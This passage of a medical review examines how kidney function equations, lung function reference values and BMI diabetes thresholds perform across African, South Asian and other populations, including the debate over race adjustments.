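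Fabian and colleagues found only six African studies from before 2022, with 777 participants in total, that had compared the equations with measured GFR. Their own group, the African Research on Kidney Disease Consortium, measured GFR with iohexol in 3,025 adults between 2016 and 2019. The researchers chose participants from community studies, mostly in rural areas, to cover a range of kidney function.

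Staff weighed each iohexol syringe before and after the injection and drew blood 5, 120, 180 and 240 minutes later. A laboratory in Johannesburg analysed all the samples. The researchers left out 447 people, mainly because of missing syringe weights or iohexol levels that did not fall steadily, and analysed 2,578. Their median measured GFR was 81, while the median estimated with the 2021 equation was 99.

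The researchers judged each equation by its bias, the median difference between estimated and measured GFR, and by P30, the percentage of estimates that fall within 30% of the measured value. P30 is a lenient test, since any estimate from 42 to 78 counts as accurate for a patient with a measured GFR of 60. American guidelines have treated a P30 of 75% as enough for good clinical decisions and 90% as the goal.

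In the table, each cell gives the bias and then P30, with patients grouped by measured GFR.

| Equation | 90 or more | 60–89 | 45–59 | Under 45 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKD-EPI 2009, no race factor | −1; 88% | +16; 63% | +26; 32% | +41; 15% | +12; 65% |
| CKD-EPI 2021 | +2; 88% | +20; 55% | +31; 25% | +45; 14% | +15; 60% |
| EKFC, creatinine | −7; 88% | +12; 74% | +22; 39% | +36; 20% | +7; 71% |
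| CKD-EPI 2012, cystatin C | −15; 77% | +0.5; 74% | +10; 58% | +21; 34% | −2; 70% |
| CKD-EPI 2021, creatinine and cystatin C | −5; 88% | +10; 72% | +20; 42% | +30; 19% | +7; 70% |

None of the equations reached 75% overall, and all did worst in people with the weakest kidneys. Measured GFR was below 60 in 501 people, but the 2021 equation estimated a GFR below 60 for only 134 people, the 2009 equation for 170 and EKFC for 218. The race factor made the overestimates worse. A doctor relying on these estimates would miss many patients who could benefit from treatment, and might give some of them too much of a drug that the kidneys remove.

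The kidneys also filter cystatin C, a small protein whose level does not depend on muscle or diet. The cystatin C equation put 21% of people below a GFR of 60, close to the measured 19%, partly because its overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. It placed only 49% of people in the correct one of the four GFR groups, about the same as the 2009 and 2021 creatinine equations.

### How much of the error came from the measurements

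Measuring iohexol clearance in rural clinics is difficult, and a mistimed sample or a badly weighed syringe gives a wrong GFR. If the measurements were noisy, the equations could look worse than they were. Noise also distorts the comparison by measured GFR group. Someone whose measured GFR is too low by chance is placed in a low group, where even a perfect equation would seem to overestimate. The cystatin C results look partly like this, with a bias of −15 in the highest group, +21 in the lowest and almost none overall.

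Fabian and colleagues tested the objection by repeating the analysis with the best measurements. They kept only people whose iohexol levels fell along an almost perfectly smooth curve and whose bodies had diluted the dye by a normal amount. P30 rose from 65% to 71% for the 2009 equation and from 70% to 78% for cystatin C. The revised Lund-Malmö equation, a creatinine formula from Sweden, reached 87%.

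Measurement noise explains a good part of the poor accuracy, and the finding that no equation exceeds 75% accuracy depends on including the less reliable measurements. But the stricter rule also removed most of the people with the worst kidney function, whose share fell from 6% to 2%. Since every equation is more accurate in healthy people, some of the improvement came from having fewer people with severe disease in the sample. The researchers kept the full data for their main results because kidney disease can upset the body's fluid balance, so requiring normal dilution may exclude people who have the disease.

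Random noise also cannot easily explain why creatinine overestimated GFR on average. The researchers report that the bias stayed higher than in studies elsewhere even with the best measurements. A systematic difference between markers might explain some of it. The American equations are based mostly on iothalamate rather than iohexol, and the kidneys secrete iothalamate as well as filter it. Raising every iohexol result by 5% to allow for this improved the CKD-EPI creatinine equations only slightly. According to Fabian's review, the two markers differ by about 10% in blood tests. Even a 10% correction would raise the median measured GFR only from 81 to 89, less than halfway to the estimated 99.

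### Two ways to measure creatinine

The laboratories in the study also used different methods to measure creatinine. Those in Malawi and South Africa used the Jaffe method, a colour reaction from 1886, while Uganda's used a newer enzymatic method. When the researchers tested the same samples both ways, the enzymatic result was higher by a median of 9.29 micromoles per litre, or about 0.11 milligrams per decilitre.

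The Jaffe reaction also detects other substances in the blood, which makes creatinine look too high. Manufacturers compensate by subtracting a fixed amount, usually 18 to 26 micromoles per litre. In a thin or wasted patient with little creatinine, the subtraction can be too large, so the laboratory reports a falsely low creatinine and a falsely high GFR.

For the 50-year-old man, a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL by the enzymatic method would be about 1.09 mg/dL by the Jaffe method. His GFR by the 2021 equation would then be 82 instead of 74, a change of eight points, compared with 11 for the American race factor. Fabian and colleagues added 9.29 µmol/L to every creatinine result from Malawi and South Africa before calculating GFR. Without this correction, the equations overestimated GFR by even more, so the difference between the assays did not cause the overestimation.

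In 2006 an American expert group recommended that laboratories worldwide switch to the enzymatic method, but most African laboratories still use Jaffe because it is cheaper. At a Johannesburg clinic, Jaffe creatinine rose artificially when staff took more than six hours to process a sample, while the enzymatic result did not. A Jaffe result could therefore be too low because of the fixed subtraction or too high because the sample reached the laboratory late.

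### Why a local equation did not help

The consortium then tried to build a better creatinine equation from its own data. Age, sex and creatinine together explained only 20% to 25% of the variation in measured GFR, and adding body mass index made almost no difference. This was partly because most of the volunteers had fairly similar kidney function, which left less variation for any formula to explain. But the relationship between creatinine and GFR also varied between volunteers in ways that age, sex and weight could not account for.

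When the predictors are weak, a fitted equation gives estimates close to the average, so the new equation overestimated low GFRs and underestimated high ones. The researchers tested it on 651 people whose GFR had been measured with radioactive markers, mostly during kidney care or donor checks. It correctly identified 95% of those with a GFR of 60 to 89, compared with 68% for the 2021 equation. Using local data removed some of the average error but made the equation worse at detecting disease. It identified only 39% of those with a GFR below 60, compared with 67% for CKD-EPI and 73% for Lund-Malmö.

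The researchers instead used multiple imputation to estimate how common impaired function was. This method gives each person a range of plausible GFRs, based on people of similar age, sex and creatinine whose GFR was measured. It keeps the natural spread that a single best estimate would lose. Among 24,155 people in Burkina Faso, Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, South Africa and Uganda, the share with a GFR below 60 was 5 to 15 percentage points higher than with creatinine equations, and more than twice as high overall.

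Creatinine equations very probably miss many cases in these populations, but the exact factor by which they undercount is uncertain. Errors in the iohexol measurements would widen the spread of GFR values and push some healthy people below 60. In the group of 651, the method predicted that 21% would be below 60, but the true figure was 17%. Each person also had only one measurement, while a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease requires a low GFR for three months. As Fabian and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has established what GFR is normal in African populations or whether 60 is the right threshold there.

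### Results from other African countries

In *Widely-used kidney function tests may underestimate scale of kidney disease in Africa*, a statement from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, Fabian calls the equation "wrong for 1.4 billion people". The evidence doesn't support so broad a claim, because researchers in Central and West Africa got different results.

In *Performance of creatinine- or cystatin C-based equations to estimate glomerular filtration rate*, Bukabau, Yayo and colleagues (2019) measured iohexol clearance in 210 adults in Kinshasa, Democratic Republic of Congo, and 284 in Abidjan, Ivory Coast. The 2009 equation had no bias and a P30 of 77.7% without the race factor, but including the factor made it overestimate GFR by 13 and lowered P30 to 64.6%. Using cystatin C did not clearly improve performance.

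In Kinshasa and Abidjan, the 2009 equation underestimated GFR by about 8 in people with a GFR below 60, whereas in the three-country study it overestimated GFR by 26 or more. Only 80 people in Kinshasa and Abidjan had a GFR this low, and just 31% of their estimates fell within 30% of the measured value, so the equation was unreliable below 60 in both studies.

The marker cannot explain this, since both studies used iohexol, and the median body mass index was 24 in both. But men in Kinshasa and Abidjan had a higher median creatinine (1.04 mg/dL) than men in Uganda (0.83) or Malawi (0.98), although their measured GFR was within the range of the men in the other study. The relation between creatinine and kidney function therefore seems to vary within Africa, perhaps because of diet, muscle or laboratory methods, and a single correction for the whole continent would fail as the American one did.

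Delanaye and colleagues found more evidence against grouping patients by race. People in Congo and Ivory Coast had almost the same creatinine as White Europeans matched for age, sex, body mass index and measured GFR, but Black people in Paris had clearly higher creatinine than matched White Europeans. The median creatinine in healthy men was 0.90 in White Europeans, 0.96 in the African group and 1.02 in the Black Parisians. With these medians, EKFC would estimate the 50-year-old man's GFR at 70, 75 and 81, respectively.

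The median for Black Parisians came from only 90 kidney donors, 42 of them men, but using it still improved the results there. Changing $Q$ works much like recalibrating a risk score. It shifts the estimates for everyone of the same sex up or down together, but it cannot account for differences in muscle mass among them.

A smaller study, *Estimating Kidney Function in HIV-Infected Adults in Kenya* (Wyatt, Schwartz and colleagues, 2013), measured GFR in adults with HIV who had not started treatment. In those with a GFR of 90 or more, 80% to 92% of estimates were within 30% of the measured value, depending on the equation. Accuracy was poor in the few people below 90, and removing the race factor improved accuracy.

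Other studies have compared the equations only with one another. *The New Creatinine-Based Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) 2021 Equation* (2024) applied the American equations to 533 Kenyans without symptoms. The 2009 equation with the race factor put 6.4% of them in the 60–89 group, and the 2021 equation put 14.3% there.

*Impact of creatinine-eGFR equations on chronic kidney disease stratification* (2025) covers 10,864 results from a hospital in Ghana. The share of results with an eGFR below 60 mL/min/1.73 m² was 8.8% with the MDRD equation and its race factor, 11% with CKD-EPI 2021, 14.8% with EKFC and 19.9% with MDRD without the race factor. Removing the race factor from MDRD could therefore move about 110 of every 1,000 results from normal or mildly reduced to possible kidney disease. Without measured GFR, the study cannot show which equation was most accurate,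 and it is not necessarily the one that gives the most results below 60.

### Cystatin C

Because cystatin C does not depend on muscle, researchers hoped that one equation would work for everyone. The European consortium replaced creatinine with cystatin C in the EKFC formula. According to I.M. Matters (2023), a newsletter of the American College of Physicians, the consortium calculated the healthy median from 227,643 patients in Sweden and tested the equation on White and Black people in Europe, the United States and Africa. The scaling factor is the same for every race and both sexes. *Cystatin C-based equation to estimate GFR* reports that the new equation was more accurate than commonly used equations, but the African group had only 508 people.

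Factors such as smoking, obesity, inflammation, thyroid disease and steroid drugs also affect cystatin C. In Paris, Lahens and colleagues found that cystatin C equations underestimated GFR in people with HIV and overestimated it in people of sub-Saharan African origin. The underestimation in people with HIV matters in southern Africa, where 21% of the South African women in the three-country study had HIV. An equation that combines creatinine and cystatin C can help when a condition affects the two markers in opposite directions, but HIV lowered the estimates from both.

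In a master's dissertation, *Evaluating the accuracy of the CKD-EPI equations*, Mudiwa (2024) used the three-country data to develop African equations based on cystatin C. The equations were 93% to 95% accurate for people with a GFR of 90 or more, the group in which existing equations already work well. Mudiwa also trained machine-learning models to classify patients, with an AUROC between 0.93 and 1. Scores near 1 are surprising for data in which age, sex and creatinine explained so little, even with cystatin C added. The models would have to perform as well in another group of patients before a clinic could rely on them.

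Cost is the more immediate obstacle to using cystatin C. *Comparison of the prevalence and associated factors of chronic kidney disease*, a study of young people with HIV in Uganda, notes that the test is more expensive there than creatinine and harder to get.

### India, Pakistan and East Asia

The 2021 equation performed even worse in the largest of the recent Indian studies than in the African one. In *Recalibration of the European Kidney Function Consortium eGFR Equation* (Yadav, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), researchers measured iohexol clearance in 1,174 adults in northern and southern India, 615 of them healthy and 559 with kidney disease. The 2021 equation overestimated GFR by an average of 14.4, and only 49% of its estimates were within 30% of the measured value. Nearly half of the participants were strict vegetarians, and low protein intake and low muscle mass both reduce creatinine.

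Median serum creatinine in healthy Indians was 0.81 mg/dL for men and 0.63 mg/dL for women, both below the European values. Healthy Indians under 40 had a median measured GFR of 90 mL/min/1.73 m², below the 107 that EKFC assumes. The researchers tried changing the creatinine and GFR values in the equation separately, then together.

| Equation | Average bias | P30 | The man of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
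| CKD-EPI 2021 | +14.4 | 49% | 74 |
| EKFC, European values | +9.9 | 58% | 70 |
| EKFC, Indian creatinine median | +4.9 | 64% | 62 |
| EKFC, Indian normal GFR | −1.2 | 69% | 59 |
| EKFC, both Indian values | −5.4 | 64% | 52 |

Yadav and colleagues prefer the version with the Indian GFR and the European creatinine median because it fitted best. But EKFC is meant to pair a population's healthy creatinine with its healthy GFR, and this version mixes two populations. It also still falls below the 75% standard. The researchers tested it on the same people they had used to adjust it, although they also checked it by repeatedly holding back a tenth of the data.

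The Indian laboratory measured creatinine with the Jaffe method, so some of the difference between the Indian and European medians may come from the assay rather than from diet or muscle. A hospital that uses the enzymatic method could find that a median of 0.81 is too low for its own patients.

The lower GFR in healthy people also raises a question about the threshold of 60, which is 44% below the normal value that EKFC assumes for young Europeans but only 33% below the Indian median. Some Indians below 60 may not be ill if healthy Indian kidneys filter less without any harm. But poor growth or early disease may have already lowered the median, in which case adopting 90 as normal would hide the damage. Only studies that follow people to see who develops kidney failure can show which explanation is right.

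*A Systematic Review Evaluating Estimated GFR Performance in South Asian Populations* (Gama, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) combined 35 groups totalling 4,725 people, including 2,389 Indians and 1,198 Pakistanis. Creatinine equations generally overestimated GFR. The 2021 creatinine equation had a pooled P30 of 41%, but the confidence interval ran from 16% to 72%. P30 was 72% with cystatin C alone and 79% to 82% with equations that used both markers.

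The results varied so much between studies that the averages are a poor guide to any one clinic. Fourteen of the groups had their GFR measured by a camera-based method that is less reliable than blood sampling, but leaving out those groups barely changed the ranking of the equations. Gama and colleagues suggest further tests of EKFC and of a version of CKD-EPI adjusted for Pakistan.

Researchers in China and Japan also tested the American equations on local patients and published modified versions. Fabian's review describes unresolved disagreements between studies in China, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Thailand.

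### What kidney organizations recommend

The international guideline group Kidney Disease: Improving Global Outcomes (KDIGO) no longer recommends a race factor for Black patients. Yadav and colleagues note that its guidelines accept the CKD-EPI, EKFC and Lund-Malmö equations for adults. American organizations favour CKD-EPI 2021. According to *CYSTATIN C*, the European federation of laboratory medicine keeps the 2009 equation without the race factor and encourages wider use of cystatin C.

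Good evidence from Europe supports the European preference for EKFC. Delanaye and colleagues found that in White Europeans the 2021 equation overestimated GFR by 5 and had a P30 of 80.9%, while EKFC had almost no bias and a P30 of 86.9%. Several of them belong to the consortium that created EKFC. *CKD-EPI and EKFC GFR estimating equations* found both families accurate enough for clinical use in a test on 4,050 adults. Its authors include Levey, the lead author of the 2009 CKD-EPI equation. Neither result shows which equation to use in Malawi or India, where both families overestimated GFR.

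For Africa, Fabian recommends using the 2009 equation without the race factor as a first test, confirming a diagnosis with cystatin C, and switching to enzymatic creatinine assays. Delanaye and colleagues prefer EKFC with a local median, which a laboratory can calculate from healthy donors or its own records. In the three-country study, EKFC did somewhat better than the 2009 equation even with its European median, but it still identified fewer than half as many people with a GFR below 60 as the iohexol test. A doctor whose thin or malnourished patient has a normal estimate therefore has good reason to request cystatin C, where the laboratory offers it.

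## Lung function and the dispute over separate reference values

To test the lungs, a patient takes the deepest breath possible and blows it into a spirometer as hard and as long as they can. The total volume exhaled is the forced vital capacity (FVC), and the volume exhaled in the first second is the FEV1. Asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) narrow the airways, so FEV1 falls more than FVC and the FEV1/FVC ratio drops. If FEV1 and FVC are both low but their ratio is normal, the lungs may be small or stiff, but only a separate test of total lung capacity can confirm this.

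Doctors compare a patient's result with a predicted value, which is what a healthy person of the same age, sex and height would typically blow. They also use a lower limit of normal, which 5% of healthy people fall below. The most widely used equations come from the Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI), an international network of researchers. Its 2012 equations were based on data from 74,187 healthy non-smokers and gave separate values for White people (57,395 of the total), South East Asians (8,255), North East Asians (4,992) and African Americans (3,545). For everyone else, including Indians, they gave an average of the four, called "Other".

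In 2022 the network produced a single set of reference values, GLI Global, from the same data. *A Race-neutral Approach to the Interpretation of Lung Function Measurements* (2023) describes the method, which weights the data so that each of the four groups counts equally. Each African American in the data therefore counts about 16 times as much as each White person. The user no longer enters a race, but the result still depends on which groups the researchers chose to average.

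### One patient and three predictions

The software function *getLMS_GLIgl* contains the GLI Global formulas. For men, with height $h$ in centimetres and age $a$ in years, the predicted FEV1 in litres is

$$M = \exp\big(-11.40 + 2.463\ln h - 0.0114\ln a + \text{age correction}\big)$$

The age correction comes from a table. The lower limit is

$$M \times (1 - 1.645\,L\,S)^{1/L}$$

where $S$ is the spread of healthy results around the prediction and $L$ allows for a lopsided distribution. For a man of 40, $L$ is 1.227 and $S$ is about 0.14, so the lower limit is about 76% of the predicted value.

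*Race and Ethnicity in Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* (Bhakta, Bime and colleagues, 2023) gives the 2012 values for a six-foot, 40-year-old man with an FEV1 of 3.50 litres. The GLI Global values below are estimates based on the 2012 average, because GLI Global's predictions are close to it.

| Equations | Predicted FEV1 | Lower limit | Result of 3.50 litres |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLI 2012, White | 4.50 | 3.56 | 78% of predicted, low |
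| GLI 2012, African American | 3.84 | 2.95 | 91% of predicted, normal |
| GLI Global | about 4.2 | about 3.2 | about 83% of predicted, normal |

If the laboratory switches to GLI Global, this result changes from low to normal for a White man and stays normal for a Black man. A Black man with an FEV1 of 3.00 litres would go from normal to low, because that value is above the African American limit but below the global one.

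### Whether a lower normal hides harm

American medicine has long used separate lung function values for Black and White people. In 1974 Charles Rossiter and Hans Weill studied asbestos workers in Louisiana and proposed lowering the predicted values for Black workers by 13.2%. They argued that Black and White workers lived and worked in similar conditions, so genes were the main explanation for the difference in their lung function.

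Bhakta and colleagues object that researchers usually define "healthy" as never having smoked and having no known lung disease or symptoms. Someone who was born early, went hungry as a child or grew up breathing smoke from a cooking fire can meet that definition even if their lungs never grew to full size. If such childhoods are more common in one group, its average lung function is lower, and a separate equation for that group treats the loss as normal. A doctor may then miss disease in a patient from that group, and health officials may see no problem to fix.

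Deprivation could plausibly contribute to the racial gap in lung function, but income and education explain less of it than deprivation's large effect on FEV1 would suggest. Two meta-analyses found that FEV1 was about 400 millilitres lower in disadvantaged children and young adults than in others, while the White and African American predictions for the 40-year-old man differ by 660 millilitres. In American survey data, poverty and education accounted for about 10% of the difference between Black and White people, and a systematic review found estimates for FEV1 from 2% to 43%. Adult income is a poor measure of childhood deprivation, so the true share could be higher.

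Another explanation is that Black people have shorter trunks for their height, and so less room for the lungs. When the developers of GLI Global reanalysed data from 6,984 Americans, sitting height made predictions slightly more precise but did not account for the differences between groups. Genetic ancestry is also associated with lung function, but it tends to correlate with where and how people live. Nobody has found a marker that could replace race in predicting lung function, as the Duffy genotype can for neutrophil counts.

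A single standard can also do harm. In 1978 the American workplace safety regulator proposed a 15% adjustment for Black cotton workers because it feared that unadjusted tests would keep them out of jobs. Unadjusted tests could now keep Black applicants out of firefighting, commercial diving and the armed forces, and raise their life insurance premiums. Instead of rejecting applicants with borderline results, employers could test them further, or hire them and monitor their lungs. However, Bhakta and colleagues have no data on whether a lower result means a higher risk at work.

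How the choice of equation affects care depends on the medical decision being made. Bhakta and colleagues describe two hypothetical men, both aged 60 and 176 centimetres tall. One has scarred lungs and an FVC of 1.6 litres, which is 42% of predicted by the African American equation and 38% by the 2012 average equation. Doctors refer patients below 40% for a possible transplant, so he would be referred only under the average equation. The other man needs part of a lung removed because of cancer. His predicted FEV1 after surgery is 31% of normal by the African American equation and 28% by the average equation. Patients below 30% need an exercise test before surgery, so he would need one only under the average equation.

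Some patients may lose the chance of an operation. In an interview with HCPLive (2026), a commentator named Ramsey described research in which surgeons were less likely to operate when they saw race-neutral results. Ramsey said nobody knows whether those patients would have done worse after surgery. If they would have, the surgeons' caution would protect them.

### How many people change category

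Researchers compared the two sets of equations on 369,077 people in American and British datasets. Using data on 17,067 of them from a representative national survey, they estimated that switching to GLI Global would add or remove a finding of impaired breathing for about 12.5 million people in the United States.

| Change after switching to GLI Global | Black Americans | White Americans |
|---|---|---|
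| Low FEV1 or FVC with a normal ratio | +2.34 million | −5.37 million |
| Moderate to severe COPD | +428,000 | −1.10 million |
| Disqualified from firefighting | +754,000 | −1.27 million |
| Veterans' disability payments per year | +$1.10 billion | −$0.52 billion |

In the whole population, 2.46 million people would be newly classified as having low lung volumes with a normal ratio, and 7.16 million would no longer be classified that way. The debate has mostly concerned missed disease in Black patients, but many more White patients would go from abnormal to normal. Some of them may have early disease that doctors would then be slower to investigate. The firefighting figures include many people who would never apply for the job.

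The finding of obstruction would change for 3.2 million people, of whom 2.64 million would gain it and 565,000 would lose it. The typical ratio of FEV1 to FVC hardly differs between ethnic groups, so most of these changes come from a different lower limit for the ratio.

### Symptoms, decline and death

In the American and British data, GLI Global and the African American equations were about equally good at identifying who became ill. Their C-statistics differed by no more than about 0.01 for breathlessness, hospital admission, new lung disease and death. If the African American equations hide disease, GLI Global should have predicted these outcomes better.

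This result is weaker evidence than it looks because the C-statistic measures only how patients are ranked. Switching equations raises or lowers the predicted values of everyone in a racial group by a similar proportion, which barely changes the ranking within that group. It does change who falls below the lower limit. With GLI Global, more Black participants fell below it, both among those who had or developed these problems and among those who did not. Fewer White participants did in both cases.

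Other studies tested whether the same percentage of predicted lung function reflects the same state of health in different groups. Bhakta and colleagues review several in which Black and White Americans with equal percentages had more similar survival, symptoms and emphysema when researchers used one equation for everybody. These results favour a single standard, but the survival evidence may be a coincidence. Black Americans die younger for many reasons, and lung disease is not a major cause of the gap, so any equation that lowers their lung results will seem to match their mortality better.

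*Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* examined how fast patients' lung function declined. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, the race-neutral GLI Global equation reclassified 19.2% of the Black patients from normal to abnormal and 15.0% of the White patients from abnormal to normal. FEV1 fell at a similar rate in Black patients whichever equation had classed them as abnormal, which suggests that the new abnormal results were not simply false positives. The pattern for FVC was inconsistent.

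Using a stricter definition of health to choose the reference population might reduce the problem. *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea* describes equations that ignore race, built after the researchers excluded people who felt well but had abnormal airways. These equations worked about as well as race-specific ones in adults over 35, although one of the two datasets had relatively few Black participants.

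### Healthy people in South Asia and Africa

Nearly all the evidence on symptoms and death comes from the United States. Elsewhere, researchers have mostly checked whether the equations fit healthy people. A z-score shows how many standard deviations a result is above or below its predicted value. If the equations fit, healthy people have an average z-score of 0, and about 5% of them fall below the lower limit of −1.645.

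*Reference equations for evaluation of spirometry function tests in South Asia* (Leong, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) reports results from 7,453 healthy adults who had never smoked, 2,662 of them in India. At least half had a low FEV1 or FVC by the White equations. The African American equations fitted best, but more than 17% still fell below the lower limit of normal, and the average z-score for FEV1 was −0.94. The study predates GLI Global, which would probably also flag too many healthy people, because its predictions are similar to those of the 2012 "Other" equations, and these fitted worse than the African American ones.

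Leong and colleagues then built South Asian equations, which brought the average z-score close to 0 in participants whose data they had set aside for testing. The equations also showed large differences within India. A man in the south had an FVC about 0.35 litres lower than a man of the same age, height and weight in the north. Diet and air pollution might explain some of this difference. Technique might also contribute, because people who stop blowing too early record a low FVC and a high FEV1/FVC ratio, and the southern participants had the highest ratios in the study.

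Children's results vary as much. *Challenges in Collating Spirometry Reference Data for South-Asian Children* combined nine studies of 8,124 children in India and Britain. Their FEV1 was on average 15% below the prediction for White children, but the gap ranged from 4% to 19% across centres, so no single correction for South Asians would suit them all. The "Other" equation fitted the North Indian data reasonably well, so GLI Global may suit some Indian children.

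The clearest test of GLI Global in Africa is a small study, *Impact of race-neutral global reference equations on spirometry interpretation in healthy children* (Nkereuwem, Edem and colleagues, 2024), which analysed results from 86 healthy children and teenagers in The Gambia. With GLI Global, their average z-score for FEV1 was −1.62, almost at the lower limit of normal, so a typical healthy child was on the edge of an abnormal result. About 53% had abnormal spirometry by GLI Global, compared with 27% by the African American equations, which also fitted poorly. A third of the children lived with tobacco smoke, so some may have had smaller lungs than they should have.

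Local equations from other African countries also predict lower values for adults than existing equations do. *Spirometric reference equations for Cameroonians aged 4 to 89 years* studied 1,777 healthy people and found the African American predictions close for children but too high for adults. In *Lung Function Testing and Prediction Equations in Adult Population from Maputo, Mozambique*, predictions based on 155 healthy adults were lower than both the GLI and the South African ones. GLI Global predicts higher volumes than the African American equations, so it would fit these adults worse.

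A poor fit shows that the equation does not describe local people, but not whether their lungs are healthy. An equation based on Gambian measurements would class most of these children as normal, even if smoke or poor nutrition had stunted their lungs. That helps a doctor trying to find asthma in one child, because a test that flags half of all healthy children is little use for identifying a sick one. But a health ministry that wants to know how much lung growth its children are losing needs a common standard. Bhakta and colleagues discussed using different equations for different purposes, but many in the group thought this too complicated and too open to bias.

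### What professional bodies recommend

In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended replacing race-specific equations with GLI Global, and the European Respiratory Society endorsed the decision. Of the 33 experts who prepared the statement, 30 agreed. One of the three dissenters believed that ancestral climates had produced inherited differences in body proportions, and another thought that dropping race would make predictions less precise. The third accepted the end of race-specific equations but objected that GLI Global was still built using race.

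Both societies' guidance still favoured GLI Global in 2026, according to *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation*. Britain's Association for Respiratory Technology & Physiology endorsed GLI Global in June 2025 (Respiratory Futures, *ARTP releases new race neutral position statement*, 2025) and accepts the "Other" equations where equipment does not yet offer it.

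Brazil has kept its own reference values. Albuquerque, Berton and colleagues (2024), in *New spirometry recommendations from the Brazilian Thoracic Association*, argue that reference values should come from the population that takes the test. They object to the GLI's 2012 equations mainly because the lower limit for the ratio of FEV1 to FVC is well below the Brazilian one, so doctors who use it miss more obstruction. This objection has little to do with race. They attribute the low limit to poor-quality tests in the GLI data, which widened the normal range. GLI Global comes from the same data, and its better weighting would not remove bad measurements.

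The Brazilian values also have gaps, because the main adult equation is based on 643 people, all of them White. The association advises using a separate equation for Black adults only when a result is borderline. Brazilian researchers found a smaller difference in lung function between Black and White adults than American researchers had, which is another reason not to use the American adjustment in Brazil.

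Cooper and Stanojevic (2026), in *Author Reply*, call for better data from more populations and a review of the thresholds. Doctors can avoid choosing a reference population by comparing patients with their own earlier results or by using FEV1Q, which divides a patient's FEV1 by a fixed volume for each sex, taken from the lowest 1% of results in people with abnormal lungs. FEV1Q predicted death and flare-ups of COPD better than percent-predicted values or z-scores. However, researchers have tested it in few populations, and doctors cannot use it to judge whether a result is unusual for someone of the patient's age and height.

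## Body mass index thresholds for diabetes in South Asians

Body mass index (BMI) is a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres. International guidelines class adults as overweight from a BMI of 25 and obese from 30. Both numbers are decision thresholds. A reference interval would work badly for weight, because its upper limit would rise as a population got heavier, even if the extra weight was making people ill.

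The BMI limit of 30 for obesity comes from studies of BMI and death in White people in Europe and the United States, as Caleyachetty, Barber and colleagues (2021) explain in *Ethnicity-specific BMI cutoffs for obesity based on type 2 diabetes risk*. South Asians tend to develop type 2 diabetes at a lower weight than White people, so researchers have looked for the BMI at which South Asians have the same risk of diabetes as White people have at 30.

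### Deriving an equal-risk threshold

The researchers first estimate how often White people with a BMI of 30 develop diabetes. They then find the BMI at which South Asians of the same age and sex develop it equally often. If $I_W(b)$ and $I_S(b)$ are the rates in the two groups at a BMI of $b$, the equal-risk threshold $t$ is the value that satisfies

$$I_S(t) = I_W(30)$$

Tillin, Sattar and colleagues (2014), in *Ethnicity-specific obesity cut-points in the development of Type 2 diabetes*, followed 2,533 Londoners for a median of 19 years. The table shows new cases of diabetes among the men per 1,000 person-years (for example, 100 men followed for ten years each).

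| BMI at the start | European men | South Asian men |
|---|---|---|
| Under 23 | 2.9 | 9.5 |
| 23 to under 25 | 4.0 | 17.1 |
| 25 to under 27.5 | 6.8 | 21.3 |
| 27.5 to under 30 | 10.3 | 32.2 |
| 30 or more | 17.1 | 39.2 |

European men with a BMI of 30 or more developed diabetes at a rate of 17.1. South Asian men had the same rate at a BMI of 23 to 25, so their equal-risk threshold is near that range. This estimate is rough because the European group includes men with BMIs well above 30 and the rates are not adjusted for age.

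To estimate the threshold more precisely, the researchers fitted smooth curves to the combined data for men and women, adjusting for age and sex. The estimate for South Asians was 25.2 (95% confidence interval 23.4 to 26.6). Including women probably raised the estimate, because South Asian women with a BMI of 30 or more developed diabetes about as often as European women in the same BMI range (22.5 against 23.8). But the study had only 136 South Asian women, 29 of whom developed diabetes, which is too few to show much about whether women need a different threshold.

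### The study of 1.47 million people in England

Caleyachetty and colleagues used the same method on a much larger group. They linked records from general practices in England between 1990 and 2018 to hospital records and selected adults without type 2 diabetes. They used each person's first recorded BMI and ignored the following 12 months, because people newly diagnosed with diabetes may already be trying to lose weight.

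The analysis included 1,472,819 people, of whom 97,823 (6.6%) developed type 2 diabetes over a median of 6.5 years. White people with a BMI of 30 developed it at a rate of about 10 per 1,000 person-years, according to the news service medwireNews. The other groups reached that rate at a lower BMI.

| Group | People | Same risk as White people at 30 (95% CI) | Same risk as White people at 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
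| South Asian | 75,956 | 23.9 (23.6–24.0) | 19.2 |
| Arab | 2,764 | 26.6 (26.5–27.0) | 22.1 |
| Chinese | 10,934 | 26.9 (26.7–27.2) | 22.2 |
| Black | 49,349 | 28.1 (28.0–28.4) | 23.4 |

The South Asians in the study had an average BMI of 25.1, which is above the obesity threshold. The overweight threshold, 19.2, is barely above 18.5, the level below which doctors class people as underweight, so almost no South Asian adult would have a healthy weight by these limits.

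The BMI thresholds for diabetes varied among South Asians, from 21.2 kg/m² for Bangladeshi people to 24.3 for Indian and Nepali people. A single South Asian threshold of 23.9 would be 2.7 kg/m² too high for Bangladeshi patients. The thresholds also varied among Black people, from 26.0 for those who identified as Black Caribbean to 29.9 for those who identified as Black British.

The confidence intervals are narrow because the study was large, but they do not account for errors in the records. Doctors who know that South Asians are at higher risk may test them more often and so diagnose more of their cases, which would make the threshold too low. Tillin and colleagues found some of their cases by giving participants from every ethnic group a glucose tolerance test, which reduces this problem and might explain part of the gap between 25.2 and 23.9. Diagnoses also depend on the accuracy of the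 tests, including HbA1c, which some blood conditions distort.

Other studies of South Asians outside Asia give different thresholds. A Canadian study cited by Tillin and colleagues put it at 24. Hospital Pharmacy Europe reports a threshold of 22, based on 490,288 people in UK Biobank, with only small differences between Indian and Pakistani participants. The evidence strongly supports a threshold well below 30, but not a figure as precise as 23.9.

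### Why diabetes begins at a lower weight

BMI does not distinguish fat from muscle or show where fat is stored. The Indian guideline *RSSDI clinical practice recommendations for the management of type 2 diabetes mellitus* (2017) describes an "Asian Indian Phenotype", in which people have a lower BMI but more fat around the waist and trunk. Fat around the abdominal organs is more closely linked to insulin resistance, in which the body needs more insulin than usual to control blood glucose.

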